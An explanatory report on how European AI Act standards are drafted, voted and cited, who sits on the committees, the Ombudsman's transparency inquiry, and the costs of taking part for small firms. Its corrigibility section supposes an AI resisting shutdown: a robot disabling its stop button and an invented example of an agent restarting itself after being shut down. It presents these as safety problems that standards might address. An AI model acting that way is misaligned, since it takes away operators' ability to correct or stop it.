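# How independent researchers and small firms take part in AI standards, and how safety concepts reach them

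## How AI standards are written and who may take part

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a technical standard as a document of rules or guidance for repeated use, which a recognised body approves after the people working on it have reached consensus. Paper sizes and plug shapes come from standards. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) deal mostly with less tangible things, such as what a term means, how a company should manage risk, or how to test a model. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a presentation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the ISO definition to separate standards from the voluntary guidelines that government agencies write themselves. NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework is therefore a guideline rather than a standard, although some standards refer to it.

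ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work on AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. Standards are normally voluntary. Companies follow them because they make products compatible and save customers from having to ask how a supplier works, and in the EU companies also have a legal reason to do so.

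### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes this arrangement in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard written at the Commission's request to support a particular law is called a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it have a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities and courts presume they meet the matching legal requirements.

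The AI Act shows why a company might want this. Article 9 obliges the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or law enforcement, to reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable". Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in a guide to the Act's standards that two of them updated in 2025, point out that a standard could settle to whom the risk must be acceptable and how to judge that. A provider may ignore the standard and rely on its own reading of the law, with help from books or legal opinions, but it then loses the presumption of conformity. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) write in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that the presumption leaves the legal duty in place and shifts the burden of evidence. The provider can point to a method that the Commission has already examined instead of defending every detail of its own. Hallensleben (2025), in *Generative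 AI and international standardization*, written while he chaired JTC 21, calls harmonised standards "effectively a preferred path to compliance". A firm of ten people has a stake in their wording because it probably can't afford to work without them, as a large company with a legal department probably can.

The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers, supports Article 17 of the Act, so following it creates no presumption about, for example, a system's accuracy. It is the only AI Act standard to have completed the whole process so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists all the others as still in development.

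### From request to citation

The process starts when the European Commission issues a standardisation request, a legal act that lists the standards it wants and sets a deadline. It issued one for the AI Act in May 2023 and replaced it in June 2025. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request but rarely do. Before adopting a request, the Commission consults interested parties, and it keeps a public list that includes draft requests. An individual can read a draft there and write to the Commission about it. A small firm can also go through an Annex III organisation, one of the European bodies that receive EU funding to represent small firms, consumers, workers or the environment in standards work. Raising a missing subject at this early stage takes little effort. The 2023 request, for example, did not mention generative AI, and Hallensleben reported in late 2024 that JTC 21 had no work item on its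 specifics.

A working group of experts within the committee then writes successive drafts, trying to reuse ISO/IEC material where it can. To join the group, a person normally goes to the national standards body (DIN in Germany, AFNOR in France) and takes a seat, usually for a fee, on its mirror committee, which settles the country's comments and votes. The person then asks that committee for a nomination. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), organisations with observer status in a committee may also appoint experts. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC, the European consumer body for standards, with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. When a draft looks ready, the committee's chair judges whether there is consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, a majority of the national members can still send the draft forward.

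Public enquiry is the step most open to outsiders. The national bodies circulate the complete draft for 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks in time for an extension, and cast a first vote at the end. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, notes that any stakeholder in a member country may comment without belonging to the national body. A lone researcher can therefore propose a sentence to the committee, which must decide what to do with each comment. If the committee meets to discuss the comments, it must make attendance as easy as possible for commenters, for example by meeting online.

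Cost and timing can make it harder to comment on a draft standard. DIN (2026) sold the German and English draft of EN 18286 from €149.80, while ELOT's *prEN 18286*, a page of the Greek standards body, displayed draft text on the web. iTeh's *prEN 18286*, an entry in a commercial standards catalogue, gives 30 October 2025 as the date the draft went to enquiry. Even a 16-week enquiry starting then would have ended on 19 February 2026, but DIN's comment period ran from 20 February to 20 April. Anyone planning to comment would do well to ask the national body when comments must arrive to reach the European committee.

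Comments from different countries can also conflict. Pouget and colleagues write that the working group then finds a compromise, rejects some of the comments and risks a "no" vote later, or drops the disputed passage. A safety idea that only a few experts care about is at real risk of being dropped this way.

In the formal vote, the national bodies have eight weeks to accept or reject the final text, with one vote each. Where CEN leads the work, approval requires 55% of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. (CENELEC weights votes differently, and for standards that the Commission has requested, both bodies hold a second count among one class of members.) At this stage, only obvious editorial errors can be corrected, apart from rare technical fixes to prevent a defective standard. Other comments are held until the next review. An individual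 or a small firm has no vote here and can only argue for a "yes" or a "no" inside the mirror committee.

A committee may skip this vote if the enquiry vote was positive and it accepted no technical changes. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC went further for AI standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out what they call an exceptional and temporary measure, under which a committee can skip the vote after a positive enquiry and take up the enquiry comments in the next version. Even a good comment may then change nothing in the edition that companies start using, so it helps to take part in the committee's work before the enquiry opens.

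iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* records that EN 18286 was formally approved on 11 June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC published it in July. Each national body must then issue an identical national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. In Estonia, for example, EVS lists it as EVS-EN 18286. Most published standards are for sale, though some are free. A small firm that finds a clause unworkable can report it to its national body for the next review, which must take place within five years.

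The last steps are assessment and citation. The Commission checks the published text against its request and the law. In other fields it has hired outside consultants for this, but for the AI Act it relies on its own AI Office and research centre. Its officials also sit in JTC 21 as non-voting observers, so they can flag problems during drafting. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the Official Journal decision on EN 18286 to 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had already called it a harmonised standard in July, but the presumption of conformity began only with the citation. The standard took a little under a year to go from enquiry to citation, not counting the drafting.

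A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection to a cited standard, after which the Commission may keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A private person cannot lodge one, but can report a defect to a ministry or a member of parliament. Complaints about the process can go to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group.

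### Who drafts, who votes, and what stays confidential

National bodies appoint the experts who draft European standards in working groups, but only the national bodies vote on whether a draft becomes a standard. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* calls this the national delegation principle, under which interested parties have no vote. Formally, this puts a multinational's employee and an independent researcher on the same footing, since neither votes and both serve in a personal capacity. Under a code of conduct, experts are expected to work for the good of Europe as a whole, even if that means going against their employer's wishes.

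Participants are less equal once the work begins. CEN and CENELEC do not pay experts for their time or travel, so either the employer or the expert has to. Hallensleben, who chairs the committee, acknowledges that large companies have full-time standards staff, while people from universities and civil society fit the work around other duties and may struggle to pay the train fare. He adds that the full-time staff know the procedures better, which makes it easier for them to advance an employer's agenda. His account suggests that participation is limited more by the hours people can give than by formal permission to take part.

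Experts who take part must also keep the work confidential. They may not reveal ongoing discussions or the contents of working drafts, and the CEN-CENELEC rules keep working documents inside the cooperating bodies. A researcher therefore cannot post a draft clause online and ask colleagues to look for flaws. Outsiders also find it hard to trace who proposed or struck out a phrase. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of its Working Group 2, which drafted EN 18286. The Commission answered that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. Outsiders can read the enquiry draft and the final text, sometimes for a fee, but they usually learn what happened in between only if participants describe it in general terms.

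Contributors also assign to CEN or CENELEC the rights to exploit their text worldwide, free of charge. They may keep using their own material, such as a definition from a published paper, as long as this does not harm the joint work.

### Three ways in

ISO and IEC also use national delegation. Hallensleben counts more than 50 countries whose standards bodies run mirror committees for the international work, the European work or both, so a seat on one national committee can lead to work at both levels. The main way to take part without going through a national body is a liaison, a formal arrangement that lets an outside organisation attend and contribute but not vote. Liaisons suit associations better than individuals.

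The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, runs many of its standards projects on individual membership. People join these projects and vote as individuals. They don't need a country to nominate them, but they do need time to take part.

Open comment and open contribution require the least commitment. In its Zero Drafts pilot, NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline and then a fuller draft, and gathers reactions through listening sessions and written feedback. Participants need only send an email. NIST then submits the text to a standards body through the usual channels. Online technical communities such as OWASP, a volunteer group for software security, let outsiders write the text. In both cases, contributors lose their influence over the text once it enters a formal committee, because that committee's rules determine who may change it.

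### Corrigibility, and how far a concept gets

An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist its operators' attempts to correct it or shut it down, and ideally helps them do so. For example, if a corrigible household robot is halfway through the washing-up when its owner presses the stop button, it stops. It does not move out of reach or disable the button so that it can finish the job.

Safety researchers would like standards to adopt ideas of this kind, but "the standard covers shutdown" can mean very different things. Five steps mark how far a concept has got into a standard. All the clauses below are invented.

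1. Defined term. Invented clause: "*shutdown*: action by which an operator ends the operation of an AI system." The clause fixes a meaning and obliges nobody to do anything.
2. Listed risk or example. Invented clause: "EXAMPLE An AI agent restarts itself after an operator has shut it down." Readers now know of the problem and may think about it.
3. Recommendation. Invented clause: "The provider should design the AI system so that it does not obstruct a shutdown command." A company can skip this and still claim conformity with the standard.
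4. Requirement. Invented clause: "The AI system shall not obstruct a shutdown command from an authorised operator." A company that skips this cannot claim conformity.
5. Requirement with a test. Invented clause: "The AI system shall cease all actions within 5 seconds of a shutdown command. The provider shall verify this in 200 trials with a task unfinished, and any failure means that the system does not conform." An independent laboratory can now repeat the check.

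Bisconti and Galisai explain that in standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Drafters also separate normative text, which counts towards conformity, from informative text, which only helps the reader. Examples are informative text, such as the one in the draft of EN 18286 on the ELOT page, in which a provider places an AI system on the market by offering it for sale on a website.

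The effect of a "shall" also depends on who or what it applies to. "The provider shall consider whether the system could obstruct a shutdown command" (another invented example) is on the fourth step, but a company could satisfy it with a page of meeting notes and leave the system unchanged. This matters for a standard like EN 18286, whose requirements concern an organisation's management system. The step a requirement reaches doesn't settle its legal weight either, because even a strict "shall" brings no presumption of conformity if the Commission has not cited the standard.

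The fifth step is hard to reach in AI. Food-safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million and send a sample to a laboratory. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the AI Act standards will include similar numerical limits, because the systems are so varied and experience with them is so short. Bisconti and Galisai add that a model can respond differently to the same input on two runs, so a test has to state how much variation is acceptable. For the invented shutdown test, somebody would have to defend the 5 seconds, the 200 trials and the choice of unfinished task to experts who must reach consensus.

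## The European committee writing the AI Act standards

In Europe, anyone proposing a shutdown clause with a test would have to persuade the experts of JTC 21, a committee set up in June 2021 by the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission left the third European standards organisation, ETSI, out of the AI Act work. Corporate Europe Observatory's January 2025 report *Bias baked in* attributes this to a concern that US and Chinese companies had become dominant at ETSI. According to the report, the membership of JTC 21 matters more than that of most committees because the AI Act's standards also have to protect fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, while earlier harmonised standards dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire.

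### Counting the members without a list

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for one. The group's researchers therefore searched LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21", then added people others had described as taking part and a few more found through speaker profiles for talks and conferences. This gave them 143 names.

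Of the 143 people, 54 came from corporations, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, 13 from civil society, and 29 from none of these groups. Corporations and consultancies together make up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives work for European companies, most of which have one person on the committee. US companies account for nearly a quarter of the 54, or about 13 people, which is about as many as civil society had. Microsoft and IBM supply four current employees each. A claim that US companies dominate the committee would need evidence that their representatives are more active or better placed, because the numbers alone don't support it.

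Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. It sees no reason to think that some groups disclose their membership online more than others. But consultants may do so more than civil servants, because a seat on the committee is good advertising for a consultant and is probably less useful to a civil servant.

A bigger problem is that the search missed many people. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials with access to the register put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the researchers missed 57 people. Corporations and consultancies would then have held 39% of the seats if none of the 57 belonged to them and 68% if all of them did, so the count doesn't show whether industry had a majority.

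The European Commission's statements also leave it unclear whether industry holds a majority on the committee. In a January 2025 response, the Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, based on a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. The membership may have changed in between, or some groups may have been more likely to answer the questionnaire.

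How consultants were classified could also explain the difference. Only 38% of the people in Corporate Europe Observatory's count worked for corporations, so moving the 24 consultants from "industry" to "independents" would turn industry's majority into a minority. The Commission did not say how many experts had answered or how the task group had classified consultants. Outsiders learn little from either label, because consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them.

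Figures for some national mirror committees are firmer, because a few national bodies publish their members. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French committee, at AFNOR, while academics and researchers held 18% and civil society 4%. Of the 89 members of the British committee, at BSI, more than half came from industry, about a fifth were academics and two came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry, and the committee included more branches of Philips than civil society organisations. These committees decide how their countries vote, so the shortage of civil society members matters more on them than in the working groups.

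Many members do little, though. An officer in one national committee told the group that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. That should encourage researchers who have time to draft text, since only a handful of others may be doing it.

### One company in several national committees

Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. The branch pays the membership fee and can then ask for a place in the national delegation. A multinational can therefore argue for the same wording in a dozen national mirror committees, while a small German firm joins only DIN. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, large companies also pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no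 office.

In a JTC 21 meeting, participants hear only a speaker's name and country. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but no other affiliation. Support from employees of one company can therefore look like agreement among several countries. A longtime AI standards expert who asked for anonymity remembered people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions before it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Dornier had seen an expert defend a comment by another country's expert who worked for the same company.

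These recollections come from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and outsiders can't check them against the minutes, which are confidential. But no one in the dispute has pointed to a rule against the practice, and a company with branches in many countries has an obvious reason to use them. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, said that in a multinational's place he would send his best people to Germany and France and then repeat the message everywhere. CEN's voting rule takes population into account, so large countries are a sensible place to start.

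Some companies' employees also lead national delegations. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must keep to the position that the mirror committee agreed, but can still have influence through how they present it. One JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that a delegate can abstain in a way that prompts others to object, or ask for clarification at the right moment.

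The committee also held its February 2024 plenary meeting at Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission saw nothing unusual in the Dublin meeting. It replied that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and the next plenary took place at a university in Bath.

The European Commission called the industry majority "a functional feature" of standards, which are highly technical and need industry's knowledge. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it added that companies are the main users of harmonised standards. It also named active civil society organisations, including the children's rights group 5Rights and the non-profit Algorithm Audit. In its view, far more experts from such organisations take part in AI standards work than in other product safety work.

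Much of this is reasonable. A standard on testing AI systems would probably be poor if nobody who builds them helped write it. But this only justifies companies taking part, not letting one company speak through several countries or keeping the other participants from knowing a speaker's employer.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the meaning of risk

A company can gain influence before a European project starts by helping to write the international standard that the project borrows from. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and IEC that give priority to international work where it meets European legal and market needs. An overview published by JTC 21's chair in autumn 2024 showed that more than a third of the standards under development were highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those texts, and six of the seven editors were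 corporate representatives.

The most contested case was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations should manage their work on AI. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to an expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21, large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use 42001 to meet this requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for the European project. Using 42001 would have suited multinationals, because those already following it elsewhere would have had little extra to do in Europe.

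Other experts objected that the standard and the law cover different things. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act deals with products.

They also disagreed about the word "risk". ISO's general definition is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. In a management standard, the objectives are the organisation's own. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

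Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications. Under ISO's definition, it could weigh the chance that the software unfairly rejects older applicants against the profit from faster sorting, and judge the overall result acceptable. Under the Act's definition, profit is not part of the risk. The expert from both committees said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the ISO definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. By then, a series of AI standards already used it.

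JTC 21 eventually agreed to start its own project and go through 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the rest. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies welcomed the delay because they preferred to keep the work at ISO. The European Commission later ruled that 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" over risk and the purpose of the management system. The European text became EN 18286. The convenor of its working group is from Small Business Standards, the Annex III organisation for small firms, so large companies do not control every important post.

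The earlier text, 42001, was not adopted in the end, but it still shaped the work because its supporters could start from a finished document, while its opponents had to show where it fell short. The opponents had a legal argument, since the Act has its own definition of risk and the Commission could compare the two. The Act does not mention corrigibility. Its nearest provision is Article 14, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The article does not explicitly cover a system that resists being stopped. A researcher who wants a standard to cover such resistance would therefore have a weaker legal argument than the critics of 42001 had, so it would help to get the idea into the first draft, or into the international text that the drafters are likely to use.

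### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Most of what outsiders know about the 42001 dispute comes from interviews. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman to try to open the committee's own records, drawing on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about defective building stone in Ireland, the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law even though private bodies write them, and that the Commission must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The complainant reasoned that if the standards are law, the public should also be able to find out who writes them and how. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and open the committee's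 minutes and working documents. It based these requests on the rules for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new legislation.

The European Ombudsman (Anjinho, 2025) sent the Commission a list of questions on 26 September 2025 and asked to inspect documents by 27 October. In one, she asked how the duty of detailed monitoring fitted with the Commission's earlier claim that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it.

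The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026 and accepted much more responsibility than it had a year before. It now described its role as central before, during and after a standard is written. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice.

The Commission mostly defended the secrecy. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment does not apply to drafts, agendas and minutes, which have no legal effect. It added that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their national members. The Commission also rejected the expert-group rules, which require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said this requirement would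 exclude the companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise.

The commercial argument is plausible for draft text, because a company might not buy a standard if a nearly identical draft were free. The argument is much weaker for a list of experts and their employers, which nobody would buy in place of a standard. The argument about conflicts of interest applies to only one of the expert-group rules. CEN and CENELEC could disclose that an expert works for Microsoft and still let that person take part. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publishing the groups' composition or their documents would affect the two bodies' business model.

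Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied with the reply either. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that it had clarified how the Commission monitors the work but that important questions about transparency remained. She pointed out that the Court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for such documents.

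On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She addressed the Commission because she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, but she cannot force the Commission to comply.

The reform of the EU's rules on standards that the Commission proposed in October 2026 might achieve more. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, it would add transparency and accountability requirements and strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society and academics can take part. Standards developed under EU law would be available for free in dedicated repositories. The European Parliament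 and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to examine the proposal and can change it.

### The measures of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC were trying to speed up the process while the Ombudsman was asking for it to be more open. The Commission had wanted the AI Act standards in 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

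The officials used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC for assessing harmonised standards. It states that requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, that tests should be reproducible, and that requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. A clause that only obliged a provider to "consider" whether its system could obstruct a shutdown would probably do badly on all three criteria.

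By October 2025, the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in less than ten months, and none of the standards was finished. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October and adopted what CEN-CENELEC called an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before it went to public enquiry. The package also allowed skipping the formal vote after a positive enquiry.

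A good argument for speed is that if the duties had taken effect without standards, small firms in particular would have struggled to meet them. The drafting group may also have changed less than it seems, if only about five people were writing the text anyway. CEN and CENELEC say that they consulted the Annex III organisations before deciding, that the enquiry remains open to everyone, and that JTC 21 will start on the next version immediately after publication.

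Choosing experts who were already active is harder to defend. Those active in October 2025 were mostly people who had the time, which favours employers with full-time standards staff. A newcomer had little chance of catching up. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the committee's documents. Working group members, who would normally write the text, could only comment on someone else's nearly finished version.

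Skipping the formal vote also changes how national bodies should use the enquiry. Normally, a country can vote "yes" with comments, knowing that the committee will deal with them before the final vote. Under the October measures, a "yes" may help to publish the draft unchanged, with the comments held over. A mirror committee that considers a clause seriously wrong therefore has a reason to vote "no" at the enquiry, and individual researchers need to make their case to that committee before it votes. By the time a second edition appears, companies will have built their procedures around the first and may resist changes.

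The formal vote takes eight weeks, so most of the time saved probably comes from not having to resolve the comments first. Deferring the comments was defensible when the deadline was August 2026. On 19 November 2025, about five weeks after the boards met, the Commission presented a package of changes to the EU's digital rules, which ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) describes as an effort to reduce burdens on businesses. The package led to the deadline being postponed, which weakened the case for deferring comments.

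### Later deadlines and one cited standard

The resulting law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the duties for high-risk systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for high-risk systems that serve as safety components in products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. Legislators gave the late standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*.

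Systems already in service before the new dates generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Because of the postponement, a company that launches a system in 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to meet the requirements that JTC 21 is working out.

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported in February that the committee's work had accelerated significantly since December. The Commission had also reviewed a technical report before its submission to public enquiry. The report explains how the various standards fit together and is meant to help organisations apply them.

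EN 18286 remains the only cited standard. Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cites it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (December 2026). The other standards were all still in development when the European Parliament last updated its timeline. They are to cover the Act's articles on data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore be presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but no cited standard yet offers the same presumption that people can properly oversee or stop its system.

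If a draft entered enquiry in December 2026 and moved at the same pace as EN 18286, it would be cited shortly before the first group of duties applies in December 2027. Providers would then have very little time to adapt their systems, and a failed enquiry vote or a negative assessment by the Commission could leave them none.

If the standards do not arrive or are inadequate, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to issue its own technical rules, called "common specifications", which also bring a presumption of conformity. The Commission would then be responsible for the text, and as a public institution it has to answer to the Ombudsman and to requests for documents. It would still need technical expertise, much of which is in the companies that already supply JTC 21's experts.

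In February 2026, the European Commission said that it had no plans to adopt common specifications, because it valued the consensus that industry and society reach through standards. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its assessment. The reform it proposed that October would clarify when it can fall back on them. The Brussels Times reports that the reform would also set clearer deadlines for the standards bodies and, in urgent or highly specialised cases, let other standards organisations contribute. The Commission expects the changes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

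## Small firms in European AI standards work

The Commission hopes to reduce the average time it takes to develop a standard to four years. Even then, a small firm that joins a project at the start will have to spare somebody for all that time. The EU defines small firms as those that have fewer than 250 staff and meet certain financial limits. A micro-enterprise has fewer than 10 staff, so sending one person to a meeting takes away more than a tenth of its workforce.

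### What keeps small firms away

The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) provides the broadest evidence on why small firms stay away. It surveyed national standards bodies (NSBs) and the people they are supposed to involve, as a project of the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, where the Commission discusses priorities with industry, member states and standards bodies. A group within the forum sent questionnaires in autumn 2023 and received 210 valid replies: 161 from companies, associations, trade unions, universities and other stakeholders, 35 from national standards bodies and 14 from member states. It also held 20 interviews in spring 2024. The questions were about standards work in general, not AI.

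Every micro-enterprise that replied cited a lack of time or too many meetings as an obstacle. Larger companies did so less often, though still in significant numbers. The other common complaint was a lack of influence, cited by 66% of micro-enterprises and 75% of medium-sized firms, compared with 20% of large companies. Most of those who made this complaint blamed an imbalance of roles and representation in the committees, and only a minority blamed the national bodies for not engaging with them. The two complaints are probably connected, because someone who misses most meetings is likely to be absent when the others settle a definition.

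The percentages for individual groups rest on few replies. The share of micro-enterprises that relied on their own staff to take part was 12.5%, or one in eight, so "every micro-enterprise" may mean as few as eight firms. Small Business Standards, the Annex III organisation for small firms, led the work jointly with CEN-CENELEC and drafted the questionnaires. The report concludes, among other things, that governments should fund small-business associations, which are the members of Small Business Standards. The answers about time are still plausible, but they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how many firms have it.

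Stakeholders and national bodies disagreed most about expertise. Only 9% of stakeholders said insufficient technical knowledge kept them from taking part, while 70% of the national bodies saw it as a barrier. It matters who is right because training would help firms that lack knowledge but would be another demand on firms that lack time. According to the European Commission's report, people who answer a survey about standards probably know more than average. Firms may also be reluctant to admit that they lack knowledge.

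Other answers suggest that many stakeholders lack knowledge of the procedures rather than of the technology. About 35% knew of nothing their national body did to encourage participation. Forty-five percent were unaware of any government support, and another 45% were unsure. About half said they knew of an online platform for commenting on drafts, but when asked for its address, only about half of those gave one, and most of the addresses led to some other page. The national bodies bear some responsibility. Only 54% of them had a contact person for underrepresented groups, and 60% had no remedy when such a group was missing from a committee.

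In open answers and interviews, stakeholders mostly described the barrier as financial. They wanted national governments to pay participants directly instead of sending the money through the standards bodies. But funding helps a micro-enterprise only if it frees up staff time, and the people who understand the firm's product are usually the ones building it. The report acknowledges that funding alone may not be enough for the smallest firms and suggests that associations take part on their behalf.

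### Black Swan LUX

Black Swan LUX is an AI research and development company that spun off from the University of Luxembourg in 2015. Its expert began working on AI standards in 2018. Tantar's July 2023 slide presentation, *A journey in standardisation from an SME R&D lens*, lists the firm's aims. It wanted to develop responsible AI for anomaly detection (spotting unusual patterns in data) and to support EU policy with practical tools. It also wanted to reduce its own costs by helping to create a conformity assessment (the check that a system meets its requirements) with clear, easy-to-follow specifications.

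The firm's strategy was to pick three or four relevant initiatives and work on them actively. Emilia Tantar chaired Luxembourg's mirror committee for AI and led the country's delegation to JTC 21 and SC 42. She also took part in the CEN and CENELEC focus group on AI, which ran in 2020 and 2021, and convened its subgroup on conformity assessment. When JTC 21 started in June 2021, she became convenor of its Working Group 2, and a year later she became editor of a technical report on conformity assessment. She also contributed to the international work in SC 42.

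CEN and CENELEC published the technical report in 2024. In Small Business Standards' *2024 Experts Activities Report*, Tantar, by then one of the organisation's experts, calls the technical report the first of its kind in AI standardisation worldwide and says she brought small firms' feedback and difficulties into it. A technical report contains no requirements. But Working Group 2 also drafted EN 18286, the only AI Act standard cited so far, and the group's convenor came from a small firm. A convenor oversees the work and can influence its pace and agenda, though one who openly pushed an employer's wording would soon lose the group's trust.

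Tantar's slides don't show how many hours this took or whether the firm's costs fell. Participation is free in Luxembourg, and an individual grant from the StandICT programme also helped her. She advises choosing a focus area and warns that a contribution needs continuous support. A newcomer in Germany or France would probably find it harder to become head of delegation, because more people there want the job.

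### What a year costs a firm of five

CEN-CENELEC's *Activities for SMEs* lists the terms each country offers small firms. It gives discounts and exemptions but no annual fee in euros for a seat on a mirror committee, so the €1,000 fee in the example below is an assumption. The number of meetings, the hourly rate and the cost of travel are also assumptions. The firm in the example has five staff and sends one of them to the national mirror committee and one European working group. An hour of that person's time costs the firm €60.

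| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Seat on the mirror committee | One fee, no discount | €1,000 |
| Online meetings | 6 national and 22 European, 2 hours each | €3,360 |
| Reading drafts and writing comments | 2 hours for each online meeting | €3,360 |
| Working time for two meetings abroad | 3 days of 8 hours each, including the journey | €2,880 |
| Fares and hotels | €700 per trip | €1,400 |
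| Total | 160 working hours | €12,000 |

In Luxembourg, the same firm would pay no fee, which would cut its spending by about 8%, to €11,000. Participation is also free in Ireland and the United Kingdom, and Austrian law has prohibited participation fees since 2016. France exempts micro-businesses, so a firm of five should pay nothing. Belgium gives small firms 30% off, which would save €300 on a €1,000 annual fee. Denmark gives new members with fewer than 100 employees 50% off in the first two years and 25% off in the third. On the same fee, this would save €1,250 over three years, during which the firm would spend €33,000 on everything else at the rates in the table.

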